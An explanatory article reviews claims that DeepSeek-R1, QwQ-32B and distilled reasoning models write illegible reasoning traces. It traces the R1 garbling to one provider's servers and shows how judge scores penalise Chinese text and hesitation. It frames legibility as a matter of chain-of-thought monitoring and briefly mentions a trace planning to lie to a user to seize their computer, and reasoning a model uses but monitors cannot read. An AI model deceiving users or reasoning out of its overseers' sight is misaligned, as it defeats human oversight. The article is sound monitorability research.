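# Illegible text late in the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and other reasoning models

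## Reasoning traces, sampling and how legibility is scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, usually reads like rough notes on an exam problem, in which the model restates the question, attempts it and does some checking. In 2025 the researcher Arun Jose reported that some openly available models produced partly illegible traces on hard science questions. The traces began in readable prose and later lapsed into unrelated words, fragments and stray characters, but the final answers were clear. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist re-ran Jose's code in 2026 with a different company serving DeepSeek-R1, the best known of the models, and the garbled passages disappeared. Jose accepted in a public reply that faulty server set-ups had contaminated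 the R1 results. The high illegibility scores for a second model, QwQ-32B, do reproduce, but what they measure is in dispute.

Illegible text here means text that a competent reader cannot understand. Illegibility matters to people who monitor models by reading their traces. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trace that states a plan to lie to a user in order to gain full control of the user's computer. A monitor, whether a person or a second model, can flag such a plan only if the trace states it legibly. An illegible stretch might be noise that doesn't affect the answer, or it might be reasoning that the model depends on and nobody can check. In *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, lbernick points out that a monitor could flag every illegible trace as suspicious, but developers may not want to reject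 those outputs automatically if models perform better with such text.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

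$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The model writes the trace between two markers, then writes the answer in the same sequence, with the trace still in its context. In ordinary generation it cannot delete tokens it has already written, so a stray token becomes part of the input for every later token. The text that follows may return to normal or contain more stray tokens.

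To turn scores into probabilities, models use the softmax function, usually with an adjustable temperature $T$. In the form that Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give for text generation, token $i$ with score $z_i$ has probability

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one shifts it towards low-scoring tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with a toy vocabulary of four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 1.9%. The last token's probability falls to 0.2% at $T=0.6$ and rises to 8% at $T=2$. Real vocabularies hold many thousands of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point, so even if each has a small probability, together they can create a real chance of sampling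 nonsense.

Samplers guard against this by cutting off the tail before they draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set $S$ of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$:

$$\sum_{i \in S} p_T(i) \ge p$$

The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that a fixed $k$ can let gibberish through where the distribution is sharp. If only two tokens make sense and $k$ is 20, eighteen bad candidates can still be sampled. Top-p keeps fewer tokens when the distribution is sharp and more when it is flat. Temperature still has an effect under top-p because, as *DoubtLess* (2026) sets out, a sampler applies temperature first, then top-k and top-p. In the toy vocabulary, a top-p of 0.95 removes the fourth token at $T=1$, where the first three cover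 98%, but keeps it at $T=2$, where they cover only 92%.

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time, can trap a model in a loop. Most software uses this method when the temperature is set to zero. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports that 50–61% of greedily decoded traces ended in a loop in tests on mathematics benchmarks. Makers of reasoning models therefore tend to recommend a moderate temperature, such as 0.6, together with a top-p cut-off. A report of illegible traces means little without the sampling settings, because the same model can produce fluent text, endless repetition or nonsense depending on which settings its user or host has chosen.

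### What the training rewards

Training is the other possible cause. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, the attempts are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the reward is outcome-based, the score depends on the final answer and ignores how the trace reads. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually pure case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a reward that had two equally weighted parts. One checked the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. The other checked the format, chiefly that the reasoning sat between the designated markers, and neither part scored the reasoning text itself.

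The arithmetic of the method shows how complete this indifference is. For each question DeepSeek sampled 16 responses and gave response $i$, with reward $r_i$, an advantage relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 have the right format, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole response, so a correct response with a garbled middle is reinforced as much as a correct, fluent one. The objective doesn't reward garbled text in itself. Training will remove such text if it tends to spoil the answer, but does little to remove it if it makes no difference. The objective also restrains garbling indirectly,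 by penalising the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement.

R1-Zero reached high accuracy, but DeepSeek reports that its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The company suspects that the mixing stems from the underlying model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. To make the traces of R1, the version meant for the public, more readable, DeepSeek collected R1-Zero traces on thousands of problems and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. It had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them in a more natural style and in the language of the question, then trained R1 on the results before any reinforcement learning.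 It then added a language consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language. Later, when gathering about 600,000 reasoning examples for further training, it removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read".

DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model. Language consistency declined during training without the reward but held steady with it, while mathematics scores stayed about level and coding scores fell slightly. The reward only counts words by language, so a string of unrelated English words in reply to an English question would receive the full reward. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because it had found that higher values led to incoherent text.

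### The models, the questions and the servers

R1 has 671 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 32 billion. DeepSeek also published six models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's output. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, including the 600,000 reasoning examples from R1's development. Distilled models learn to write long traces by imitation.

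Most of the evidence on illegible traces comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. In the main R1 experiment, Jose sampled three responses to each of the first 100 questions, with the answer choices removed to make the questions harder. The resulting accuracy figures therefore cannot be compared with those from the standard test, such as the 71.5% that DeepSeek reports for R1.

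R1 is too large for most researchers to run themselves, so they rent access from a provider, a company that hosts an open model on its own servers. They often do this through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several providers. The provider chooses the software and its configuration. It may also quantize the model, storing its parameters at lower precision, for instance in eight bits each, to save memory and time. Nostalgebraist's re-run showed that two providers can both label their model DeepSeek-R1 and return text of very different quality.

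### What a legibility score measures

An experiment of this size yields hundreds of traces, many of them thousands of words long, so researchers have a language model grade them. Jose's code sends each trace to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with instructions for grading legibility. This judge returns a short explanation and a score, which is higher for text that is harder to read. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes the judge as looking for semantically meaningless text. In practice, a high score can have at least four causes, and only garbled text is illegible in the strict sense.

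The original report was about garbled text. One R1 trace in Jose's data contains the words "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot". Text like this, which nostalgebraist calls "token soup", looks almost like tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. A chemist can recognise the topic but cannot recover a line of reasoning.

Language switching can look alarming to an English reader and still make sense. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace on how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The trace works out in English that the least common multiple is 60, switches to Chinese to note that the next multiple, 120, exceeds 100, and returns to English for the answer. QwQ-32B often switches to Chinese like this. lbernick had a model translate a sample of the non-English passages and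 judge them in context, and it judged almost all of them coherent. Even so, traces with many Chinese characters were more likely to receive high illegibility scores. Wang and colleagues also found that mixing increases as puzzles get harder, so a judge that penalises mixing may make hard questions appear to produce more illegible reasoning. The effect should be modest for R1 on English prompts, where they measured very little mixing.

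In a repetition loop, the model writes the same readable passage over and over. Some judges seem to penalize this more than others. lbernick found no link between repetition and higher scores from GPT-4o, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge Emmons and colleagues used, marked some traces down for being "repetitive and circular".

Confused reasoning is the hardest of the four to separate from illegibility, because both are tiring to follow. The worst of the R1 traces that lbernick regenerated, with a score of 5, concerned a four-step synthesis in organic chemistry. The trace settles early on which groups attach to which carbon atoms. It then discusses their orientation in space at great length, reverses itself repeatedly and finally abandons the question. A reader with some chemistry can follow each step and see exactly where the reasoning fails, which is what a monitor needs to be able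 to do.

Emmons and colleagues use a different scale, from 0 to 4, on which higher means easier to read. A confused trace can earn a 4 if a person can follow it. A trace in a language other than the prompt's gets a 0, the same as gibberish, because they reason that whoever wrote the prompt is likely to be the first person to check the output. When they tested the judge on traces they had deliberately spoiled, for example by encoding the text or swapping words for nonsensical ones, legibility fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%, so the judge can evidently detect severe damage. On unspoiled traces from hard benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 99%. That figure covers only responses with correct answers, because the team didn't want failures of ability to affect the measure. It would therefore also leave out any garbled text that accompanies wrong answers.

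A single grade for a whole trace also doesn't show where in the trace the text becomes illegible. A trace that reads well for nine-tenths of its length and then becomes illegible can receive the same grade as one that is mildly disordered throughout. To tell them apart, a researcher has to split each trace into segments and grade each one separately.

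## DeepSeek-R1: garbled from one provider, readable from another

In Jose's main R1 experiment, each trace received a single illegibility score, so the headline result was a mean. According to nostalgebraist, who quoted the published figures in an online discussion, R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, QwQ-32B 3.78 and the distilled R1 models about 3.3. Another participant had cited the results as strong evidence that models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning don't reason in readable English by default.

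DeepSeek reports that it gave R1 extra training to make its traces more readable than R1-Zero's, but R1's mean score was only 0.29 lower. Either the extra training did very little for readability, or something other than training was raising R1's score.

### The server behind the 2025 result

Jose's public code repository holds three sets of R1 results on GPQA Diamond. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist traces the published figures to a run of 14 October 2025, whose mean of 4.305 and standard deviation of 2.135 closely match the published 4.30 and 2.13. That run has three responses to each of the first 100 questions, and a second run had a similar design. For the third, Jose gave R1 every question in the set once, without restricting which providers could answer or recording which ones did.

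The settings file for the main run allowed two providers on OpenRouter, Targon and Nebius, and specified Targon's fp8 (8-bit) version of R1. The logs show that OpenRouter sent every request to Targon. The published score for R1 therefore describes the model as Targon served it that month.

The worst traces from this data are illegible. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reproduces a passage containing "If X is a convince元fluoro État: girl monosand followers". The surrounding text includes the formula C5H8 and the word "Hydrogenate", so the subject is still recognisable as organic chemistry. The trace containing "PHÂN Laoboot" also includes "thus answer a 2" and ends with a boxed 2, so a monitor could at least recover its conclusion.

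Nostalgebraist had seen such text before, while running evaluations on R1 and its variants through OpenRouter. In those evaluations, R1 usually wrote long but fluent traces, even on hard questions, but on some providers' servers it occasionally lapsed into unrelated words. These lapses occurred in answers as well as traces, which suggested a fault in how the servers generated text. Nostalgebraist predicted that the garbling would vary between providers and be largely or entirely absent from DeepSeek's own service.

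Jose gave a different account. He recalled that some providers had returned readable traces, but OpenRouter marked them as serving a quantized R1. When he kept only unmarked providers, he found illegible traces fairly consistently. He added that other serving settings also varied, and that a low temperature reduces illegible text.

The two accounts differ on which copy of R1 is damaged. If Jose was right, the intact model writes garbled traces, and the providers with readable traces were running a degraded copy. The readable copy should then answer fewer questions correctly than the garbled one, or at least no more. If nostalgebraist was right, the readable copy is closer to the original and should do better.

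### The same code with Novita

When nostalgebraist re-ran the experiment in April 2026, Targon and Nebius no longer offered R1 on OpenRouter, which left only Novita and Azure. Nostalgebraist first let OpenRouter route requests to either one, but many of Azure's responses had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of tokens while still writing the trace. This had occasionally happened with Targon too. Nostalgebraist then repeated the run using only Novita and left the rest of Jose's set-up unchanged.

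| | Targon (Jose, October 2025) | Novita (nostalgebraist, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 0.76 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

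Chance cannot account for the difference in legibility. The three responses to a question are not fully independent, so a cautious estimate treats each run as only 100 observations. The standard error of the difference between the means is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.135^2}{100} + \frac{0.755^2}{100}} \approx 0.23$$

and the observed difference of 2.03 is about nine times as large.

No Novita trace scored above 5, and nostalgebraist lists three that scored exactly 5. (That would be about 1% of the total, twice the share in the table, but the difference is too small to matter.) GPT-4o described all three as "moderately legible". It criticized unfamiliar chemical notation, a convoluted attempt to name a compound and repetitive explanations. Nostalgebraist looked through the Novita traces and found none that was illegible in any meaningful sense.

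These scores also give a rough baseline for the judge. A third of the Novita traces scored 3 or more with no apparent garbled text, so a score of 3 or 4 on a hard chemistry question may reflect only dense or meandering prose. About a fifth of Targon's traces scored 7 or above, and none of Novita's did. The damage probably extended beyond that fifth, because only about 21% of Targon's traces scored below 3, compared with 67% of Novita's. This would fit a fault that left a few stray tokens in many traces and ruined some of them.

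Jose reported that 70% of R1 traces scored at least 3, 45% at least 5 and 29.4% at least 7. Nostalgebraist could not reproduce these percentages from any run in the repository, and got the figures in the Targon column instead. The published share is lower than the recomputed one at the first threshold and higher at the other two, so a mix-up between "at least" and "more than" would not explain the mismatch, because it would move all three shares in the same direction. Novita's shares are far lower than both the published and the recomputed ones.

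### A second failure to reproduce the result

The two runs were about six months apart, and OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o in the meantime. A more lenient judge would have lowered the scores even if the traces were just as garbled. lbernick, who also ran Jose's code on R1 and found no garbled text, tested this by having GPT-4o regrade the original R1 traces. The new grades were largely consistent with the old ones, so the difference was in the traces.

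The worst trace in lbernick's R1 data was the indecisive but readable synthesis attempt described earlier. lbernick checked the highest-scoring traces by hand and found no strings like those in Jose's data.

This is limited corroboration, because Targon no longer offered R1 when lbernick ran the code, so lbernick used Novita's 8-bit version. Both re-runs therefore show that Novita's R1 is readable on these questions, and neither adds a third provider to the comparison. Together, they do make it unlikely that nostalgebraist's readable results from Novita were a one-off.

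Emmons and colleagues provide evidence on R1 from outside this exchange. Their scale runs the other way, so higher scores mean more legible text. No trace from any of the five models they tested scored below 2 out of 4, the score for a trace that is partly understandable and partly nonsense. R1 averaged 99.2% of the maximum, and a 2 counts as 50%, so at most 1.6% of its traces can have scored that low. With a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, R1's average was 97.8%.

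Their restriction to correct answers is unlikely to have hidden heavy garbling completely. Of the 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or more, 18 led to correct or partially correct answers. If R1's traces in their study had been as garbled as Targon's, some garbled ones would probably have passed the filter, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess. The comparison is loose because they used a different mix of tasks and do not name the server or the temperature. Still, their result is much closer to Novita's than to Targon's.

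### Wrong answers and garbled traces

Accuracy can help decide which copy of R1 was damaged, though the totals in the table are less conclusive than they look. Novita's lead in correct answers is 3.9 percentage points. With roughly 300 responses per provider, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Novita also had 11.5 points fewer incorrect answers, a gap of about three standard errors. About two-thirds of that gap is matched by more partially correct answers and one-third by more correct ones.

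Nostalgebraist found that 42 of the 60 Targon traces with illegibility scores of 7 or more (70%) ended in an incorrect answer. The percentages in the table fit a total of 295 graded Targon traces, 119 of them with incorrect answers. That leaves 77 incorrect answers among the other 235 traces, or about 33%, so highly illegible traces were about twice as likely as the rest to end in an incorrect answer.

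This association alone doesn't show that garbling caused the errors, because hard questions might produce both garbled text and wrong answers. To account for this, Nostalgebraist compared the providers on the same questions, sorted into four groups by their average illegibility score in the Targon data. In the most illegible group, where the average was 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's.

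Question difficulty clearly contributes to the errors. On the questions where Targon's traces were most garbled, Novita's error rate was 48%, 19 points above its overall rate, although its traces were readable throughout. Targon's error rate on the same questions was 38 points above its overall rate, so about half of its extra errors might have occurred with readable text too. A fault on Targon's server is the obvious candidate for explaining the rest.

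The 30-point difference between the providers probably overstates the effect of such a fault, because nostalgebraist selected these questions for Targon's especially bad traces. Some of those traces would have been bad partly by chance, so new responses, even from the same server, would probably have been somewhat more readable and accurate. Comparing two Targon runs in the same way would show how much of the gap comes from selection. Jose's repository might allow this, since it contains a second run of similar design, but nostalgebraist doesn't report such a comparison. The overall gap in incorrect answers doesn't have this problem because it covers every question.

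Some Targon responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so they could hardly count as correct, even if their traces were readable. Nostalgebraist describes these cases as occasional but doesn't say how many there were. They could account for some of Targon's errors, and a server fault might have caused some of these unfinished responses by making traces longer.

### Why the 8-bit label settles little

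Jose's defence relied on OpenRouter's quantization labels, but they do not support it for the main run. The run's settings file specified Targon's 8-bit version, so the garbled traces came from a copy of R1 labelled as quantized. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, Novita also served R1 at 8-bit precision. Jose may have been recalling tests with other providers, but in this comparison the copies that produced readable and garbled traces had the same label.

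An 8-bit label is a poor guide to whether a provider's copy of R1 is damaged. DeepSeek released most of the model's weights in an 8-bit format, so a provider that advertises fp8 may be running them as published. The label also doesn't cover the provider's software or default settings. Higton, Tucker and Barrie found in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* that routing requests through OpenRouter undermines reproducibility even at a temperature of zero.

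Nostalgebraist's argument from accuracy does not rely on the labels. A faulty server can easily make a model both less coherent and less accurate. If Novita's copy were the damaged one, the fault would have to have made naturally garbled reasoning fluent and also reduced the number of wrong answers, which is much harder to explain. Nostalgebraist concludes that Novita's copy is closer to the model DeepSeek released.

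Nostalgebraist dismisses one objection to the conclusion, that Novita was secretly running a better model. DeepSeek released an improved version, R1-0528, in May 2025, but OpenRouter lists it under its own name, and nothing in either re-run suggests that Novita had substituted it. The accuracy evidence is not enough to identify the fault. Targon's software might have contained an error, or its sampling settings might have been unsuitable for R1, and either could produce garbled text and extra mistakes.

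### What Jose conceded and what he maintains

In a public reply to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose said he found it convincing evidence that "my results were contaminated by bad inference setups", and accepted that his paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested the model's capabilities on different providers to find out which were serving it properly, instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. In hindsight, he thought some of the results would have made a mildly interesting blog post, and he was unsure what to do with the paper.

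He also mentioned criticism that the judge had inflated some scores by penalising reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he considered this a smaller problem than the faulty servers. The Novita data support his view for R1. The judge scored a third of those readable traces 3 or higher, but none of them 7.

Jose thinks his results for QwQ-32B depend less on the provider, though he is not confident of this. He also still finds two of the paper's analyses interesting, and thinks they suggest that models get some use out of illegible text. In one, he drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions and checked whether more legible traces led to correct answers more often. He reports very little correlation overall, although on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell with legibility.

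That result seems to conflict with the Targon figures, in which highly illegible traces had about twice the error rate of the others. The two could be compatible, since the Targon figures mix easy and hard questions while Jose's analysis compares answers to the same question. A faulty server may also lower accuracy even when the trace is readable, in which case comparing traces from that server would miss much of the harm. Jose's reply does not name the model or provider used, so neither explanation can be checked from it.

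Nostalgebraist had written that the illegibility seen with Targon was not helping the model reach the right answer. Jose said the accuracy gap was evidence for this but doubted that it was strong evidence, because garbled text could be worse than clear reasoning and still better than no further reasoning. He would find that worrying, since a model would then be making better use of some text than its monitors could.

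Nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction and had meant only that R1 did no better with garbled traces than it could have done with readable ones. Nostalgebraist also suspects that Targon's garbled passages helped little even compared with stopping the trace where they began, but called this a hunch and did not test it. Comparing the two providers cannot test it, because no trace in the comparison was cut short.

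Jose also maintains that outcome-based training tends to move traces away from ordinary English, and that this wider argument holds without his paper because better evidence has since appeared. That evidence concerns other models. For R1, the Novita runs lower the mean from 4.30 to 2.28, which is below the published means for QwQ-32B and the distilled models. R1 is also no longer nearly tied with R1-Zero, though the R1-Zero score is in doubt. Nostalgebraist was sceptical of that score from the start for the same reasons, and lbernick notes that R1-Zero is no longer available through an API, which makes a re-run harder and more expensive.

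### The missing temperature

Nobody in this exchange tested the prediction that DeepSeek's own deployment of R1 would produce little or no garbled text. Nostalgebraist regarded that deployment as the only available gold standard, but DeepSeek had stopped offering R1 through its API. Nobody could resend the questions to Targon either, to find out what had gone wrong there.

Jose said that a low temperature reduces illegible text, but neither his replies nor the two re-runners' posts give the temperature of the original experiment, which is also a gap. Nostalgebraist changed only the provider, so Jose's code should have requested the same settings both times, but the two servers may still have used different temperatures. If the code left the temperature unspecified, each company would have applied its own default, and a provider can also ignore a setting it receives. A difference in temperature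 could explain some or all of the contrast between Targon and Novita.

If Targon's server sampled at too high a temperature, that would change how to describe the fault more than it would affect the case against the original result, because the garbled text would still come from the way Targon ran R1. But an undamaged copy of R1 could then produce such text for any user who chose the same temperature. Whether this happens at commonly used temperatures is unknown. Finding out requires varying the temperature on one fixed server, which neither re-run did.

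The missing details would take little space to report. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, says that its runs of R1-0528 on GPQA Diamond went through OpenRouter to the provider SiliconFlow, with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 30,000 tokens. It says these settings follow those reported by the model's developers. The runs used a later version of R1 and kept the answer choices, so they do not replicate Jose's experiment.

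Anyone can download R1's weights, so a researcher could still repeat the experiment with full control over the settings. This would require a large machine. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up about 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors. On a large enough rented machine, the researcher could run the 100 questions at several temperatures with the precision and software fixed, then change the software with the temperature fixed.

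## QwQ-32B: high illegibility scores that reproduce

QwQ-32B's mean illegibility score of 3.78 in Jose's experiment has reproduced better than R1's 4.30. According to *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, lbernick re-ran the original code on QwQ in April 2026, again with GPT-4o as the judge, and got scores about as high as the original ones, possibly higher.

An accident in the original run is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores. A problem with the server or the settings is harder to rule out, because lbernick names the provider for the R1 re-run but not for the QwQ one, and an unsuitable setting in Jose's code would affect both QwQ runs.

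A reproducible score can also measure the wrong thing. The three traces rated least legible in Novita's R1 data scored 5 but were readable, so a mean of 3.78 doesn't require any garbled text. It could come from a minority of garbled traces among clean ones, or from many readable traces that the judge rated as hard to read. The difference matters for Jose's truncation test on QwQ, which cuts traces where they start to become illegible, because a judge that penalizes Chinese could put the cut in the wrong place.

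### Steady judges that disagree with each other

GPT-4o had largely repeated its earlier grades for the R1 traces. When lbernick gave the QwQ responses to several other judge models with the same instructions, their scores differed significantly.

These two results are compatible. Suppose that judge $j$ forms its score from the amounts of garbled text $G$, Chinese text $C$ and hesitation $H$ in a trace:

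$$s_j = k_j + a_j G + b_j C + c_j H + e_j$$

Here $k_j$ is the judge's general strictness, the weights $a_j$, $b_j$ and $c_j$ set how much each feature raises the score, and $e_j$ is random error. Grading a trace twice with the same judge changes only the error, so closely matching scores show that $e_j$ is small but don't measure the weights. The scores would match just as closely if the judge gave garbled text no weight and only Chinese raised the score. A second judge with different weights could score every trace differently, even if neither judge had any random error.

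Judges that differ only in strictness still rank the traces in the same order, although the share above a fixed threshold will change. Judges that weigh features of the text differently also rank the traces differently, and comparing their scores cannot show which ranking is right. Even judges that agree completely could be wrong, because models trained on similar text may share a bias against mixed languages.

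Only human ratings can provide an outside standard for the grader's scores. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) checked a related measure, the fluency of text that mixes languages, by comparing ratings from a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with human scores from an existing dataset. The rank correlation was 0.45, which they call moderately strong, but it means the two rankings share only about 20% of their variation (0.45 squared). GPT-4o may agree with human ratings more or less closely than that when it grades QwQ. lbernick suggests using such scores as a first filter to pick out traces for people to read.

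### Chinese that makes sense

To see whether QwQ's switches to Chinese on these English questions affect its scores, lbernick searched GPT-4o's explanations of the existing grades for phrases such as "mixed language". GPT-4o tended to mention language switching when a trace contained many Chinese characters, and did so more often when it gave a high score. Traces with 100 or more Chinese characters were also much more likely to score high. (lbernick left scores of 8 and 9 out of this comparison because they had only eight traces and one trace respectively.)

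A sample of the non-English passages proved almost entirely coherent in context, so the judge appears to be penalising text that a bilingual reader could follow. However, GPT-4o-mini both translated the passages and rated their coherence, and a translator can make a muddled passage sound more sensible than it is. lbernick also drew the sample from traces with non-Latin characters and checked only their non-English snippets, so the check provides little evidence about nonsense in English.

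The link between Chinese and high scores doesn't prove that one causes the other. Long traces reach the 100-character threshold more easily than short ones, and hard questions tend to produce both long traces and other things that a judge may dislike. Translating the Chinese passages into English and regrading the same traces would isolate the effect of the language.

QwQ's frequent switching on English questions looks odd beside the results of *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran QwQ-32B on 500 mathematics problems in both Chinese and English, and it switched language on 29.2% of the Chinese versions but only 0.5% of the English ones. However, they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and that is seldom an unexpected Chinese word.

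Another of their experiments suggests that the decoding method matters. They sampled responses to English problems from a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 25% of the responses mixed languages before any further training. A 32-billion-parameter distilled model had shown no mixing on English problems under greedy decoding. The difference in size makes the comparison less reliable, but rates from greedy decoding probably understate how often a model switches languages in normal use.

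QwQ's language mixing may also depend on the subject. Wang and colleagues measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line of a trace is in the same language and rises as the languages become more evenly mixed. QwQ's entropy was 0.20 on high school chemistry and 0.44 on college chemistry, the highest of the nine science and mathematics subjects they list. These figures average over prompts in many languages, so they don't show how much QwQ mixes languages on English questions. They do suggest that mixing is most likely on advanced chemistry questions, which make up part of GPQA.

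Li and colleagues also studied why an earlier version, QwQ-32B-Preview, switches languages. Most switches were to single words or phrases that are shorter or more exact in the other language, such as "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. Others were to English technical terms or stock phrases like "Final Answer". Sometimes the model changed language after getting stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem. Preventing it from using English on Chinese prompts lowered its accuracy on the mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points, but helped on a set of Chinese college entrance questions. Both effects would be surprising if the foreign passages were noise.

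Research on language models' internals also distinguishes language switching from garbling. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tracks an internal signal associated with writing Chinese. In all five models tested, the signal rose over the tokens before an unexpected switch and peaked at the switch. Subtracting it just beforehand made switches less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's signal had almost no effect. *SASFT* (2025) had already reported the same rise. A model that switches in this way moves towards one particular language. The garbled R1 traces from Targon jumped between several languages within a sentence, which looks more like a failure in picking tokens.

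### Hesitation and what it does to a score

On hard questions, QwQ also writes sentences such as "Wait maybe I messed up" and starts again. lbernick found that traces with many such expressions were more likely to get high illegibility scores. GPT-4o's explanations mentioned backtracking or confusion more often for these traces, and more often at higher scores.

The explanations are weaker evidence than lbernick's search suggests, because it counted any word beginning with "confus" as a sign that the model was confused. GPT-4o also uses such words about the reader. For instance, it wrote that the notation in one of Novita's R1 traces "may confuse readers", and it could use the same word to criticize garbled text. Counting hesitant expressions in the traces themselves avoids this problem, but that count, like the count of Chinese characters, will tend to be higher in longer traces.

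Roytburg and colleagues had a judge count the backtracking steps in traces from 12 open reasoning models, and QwQ had the most. They also gave two much weaker models progressively longer openings of each trace, up to the whole trace, to see whether they could then find the answer. QwQ ranked fourth of the 12 on this measure. Its traces are evidently tiring to read but usable, at least on the problems in this test, which all the large models had solved. The test did not include harder questions, where garbled text would be most likely.

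A judge that penalizes hesitation will also tend to give worse scores to traces that end in wrong answers. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of particular words at the start of a new paragraph, on a mix of mathematics and GPQA questions. For QwQ, the average probability of "Alternatively" was 17.75% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 7.81% in those that ended in a correct one. For "Therefore", it was 3.59% in wrong traces and 7.58% in correct ones. An analyst who saw only the judge's scores might conclude that illegible reasoning leads to errors, when the reasoning was hesitant but legible.

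The hesitation is at least partly useful, however. When Hwang and colleagues blocked QwQ from using the words associated with wrong answers, its average accuracy fell from 74.7% to 70.1%. Blocking the words associated with correct answers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

Training can also make a model write "wait" when it has nothing to correct. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word during the reinforcement learning of another open model, OLMo-3. On one sample problem, it appeared 10 times in the starting model's trace and 36 times in the final model's, or about 4.6 and 13 times per thousand tokens. The starting model used it to question a result, while the final model also used it before restating values that were already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." If QwQ has picked up a similar habit, a judge may mistake some of these phrases for confusion.

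lbernick tested two further explanations and found no clear link to the scores for either. Repetition, measured by recurring sequences of three to five words and by how far the text could be compressed, did not go with higher scores. Some traces had odd punctuation, such as a full stop alone on a line, but there were only 29 of them, too few to tell. The result for repetition is the more informative, because it suggests that GPT-4o does not mark down every kind of tedious text.

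### Could either one create a late decline?

A trace could appear to become less legible as it goes on if Chinese text or hesitation becomes more common. For example, a judge might grade each tenth of a trace separately and add 2 points to the illegibility score of any segment with a substantial amount of Chinese. If 5% of opening segments and 30% of closing segments contain that much, the average score will rise by $2 \times (0.30 - 0.05) = 0.5$ points between the beginning and the end, even if no text is garbled. Scores would also rise if the judge penalised "wait" and "alternatively" and the model hesitated more as it ran out of ideas.

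A plot of scores against token position could show legibility worsening even if neither habit grows within a trace, because only long traces reach the later positions. If long traces contain more Chinese throughout, the average score will get worse as the short, clean traces drop out. Dividing every trace into the same number of segments avoids this, since each trace then counts once at every stage.

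The closest evidence on language switching comes from Li and colleagues, who found that when QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese prompts, longer traces had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of English. This could be because switching becomes more frequent as each trace goes on, or because long traces have a higher rate throughout. Comparing the first thousand tokens of long and short traces would help distinguish these explanations. Their analysis uses only total length, but the data for this comparison should exist because their detection program records the position of each switch.

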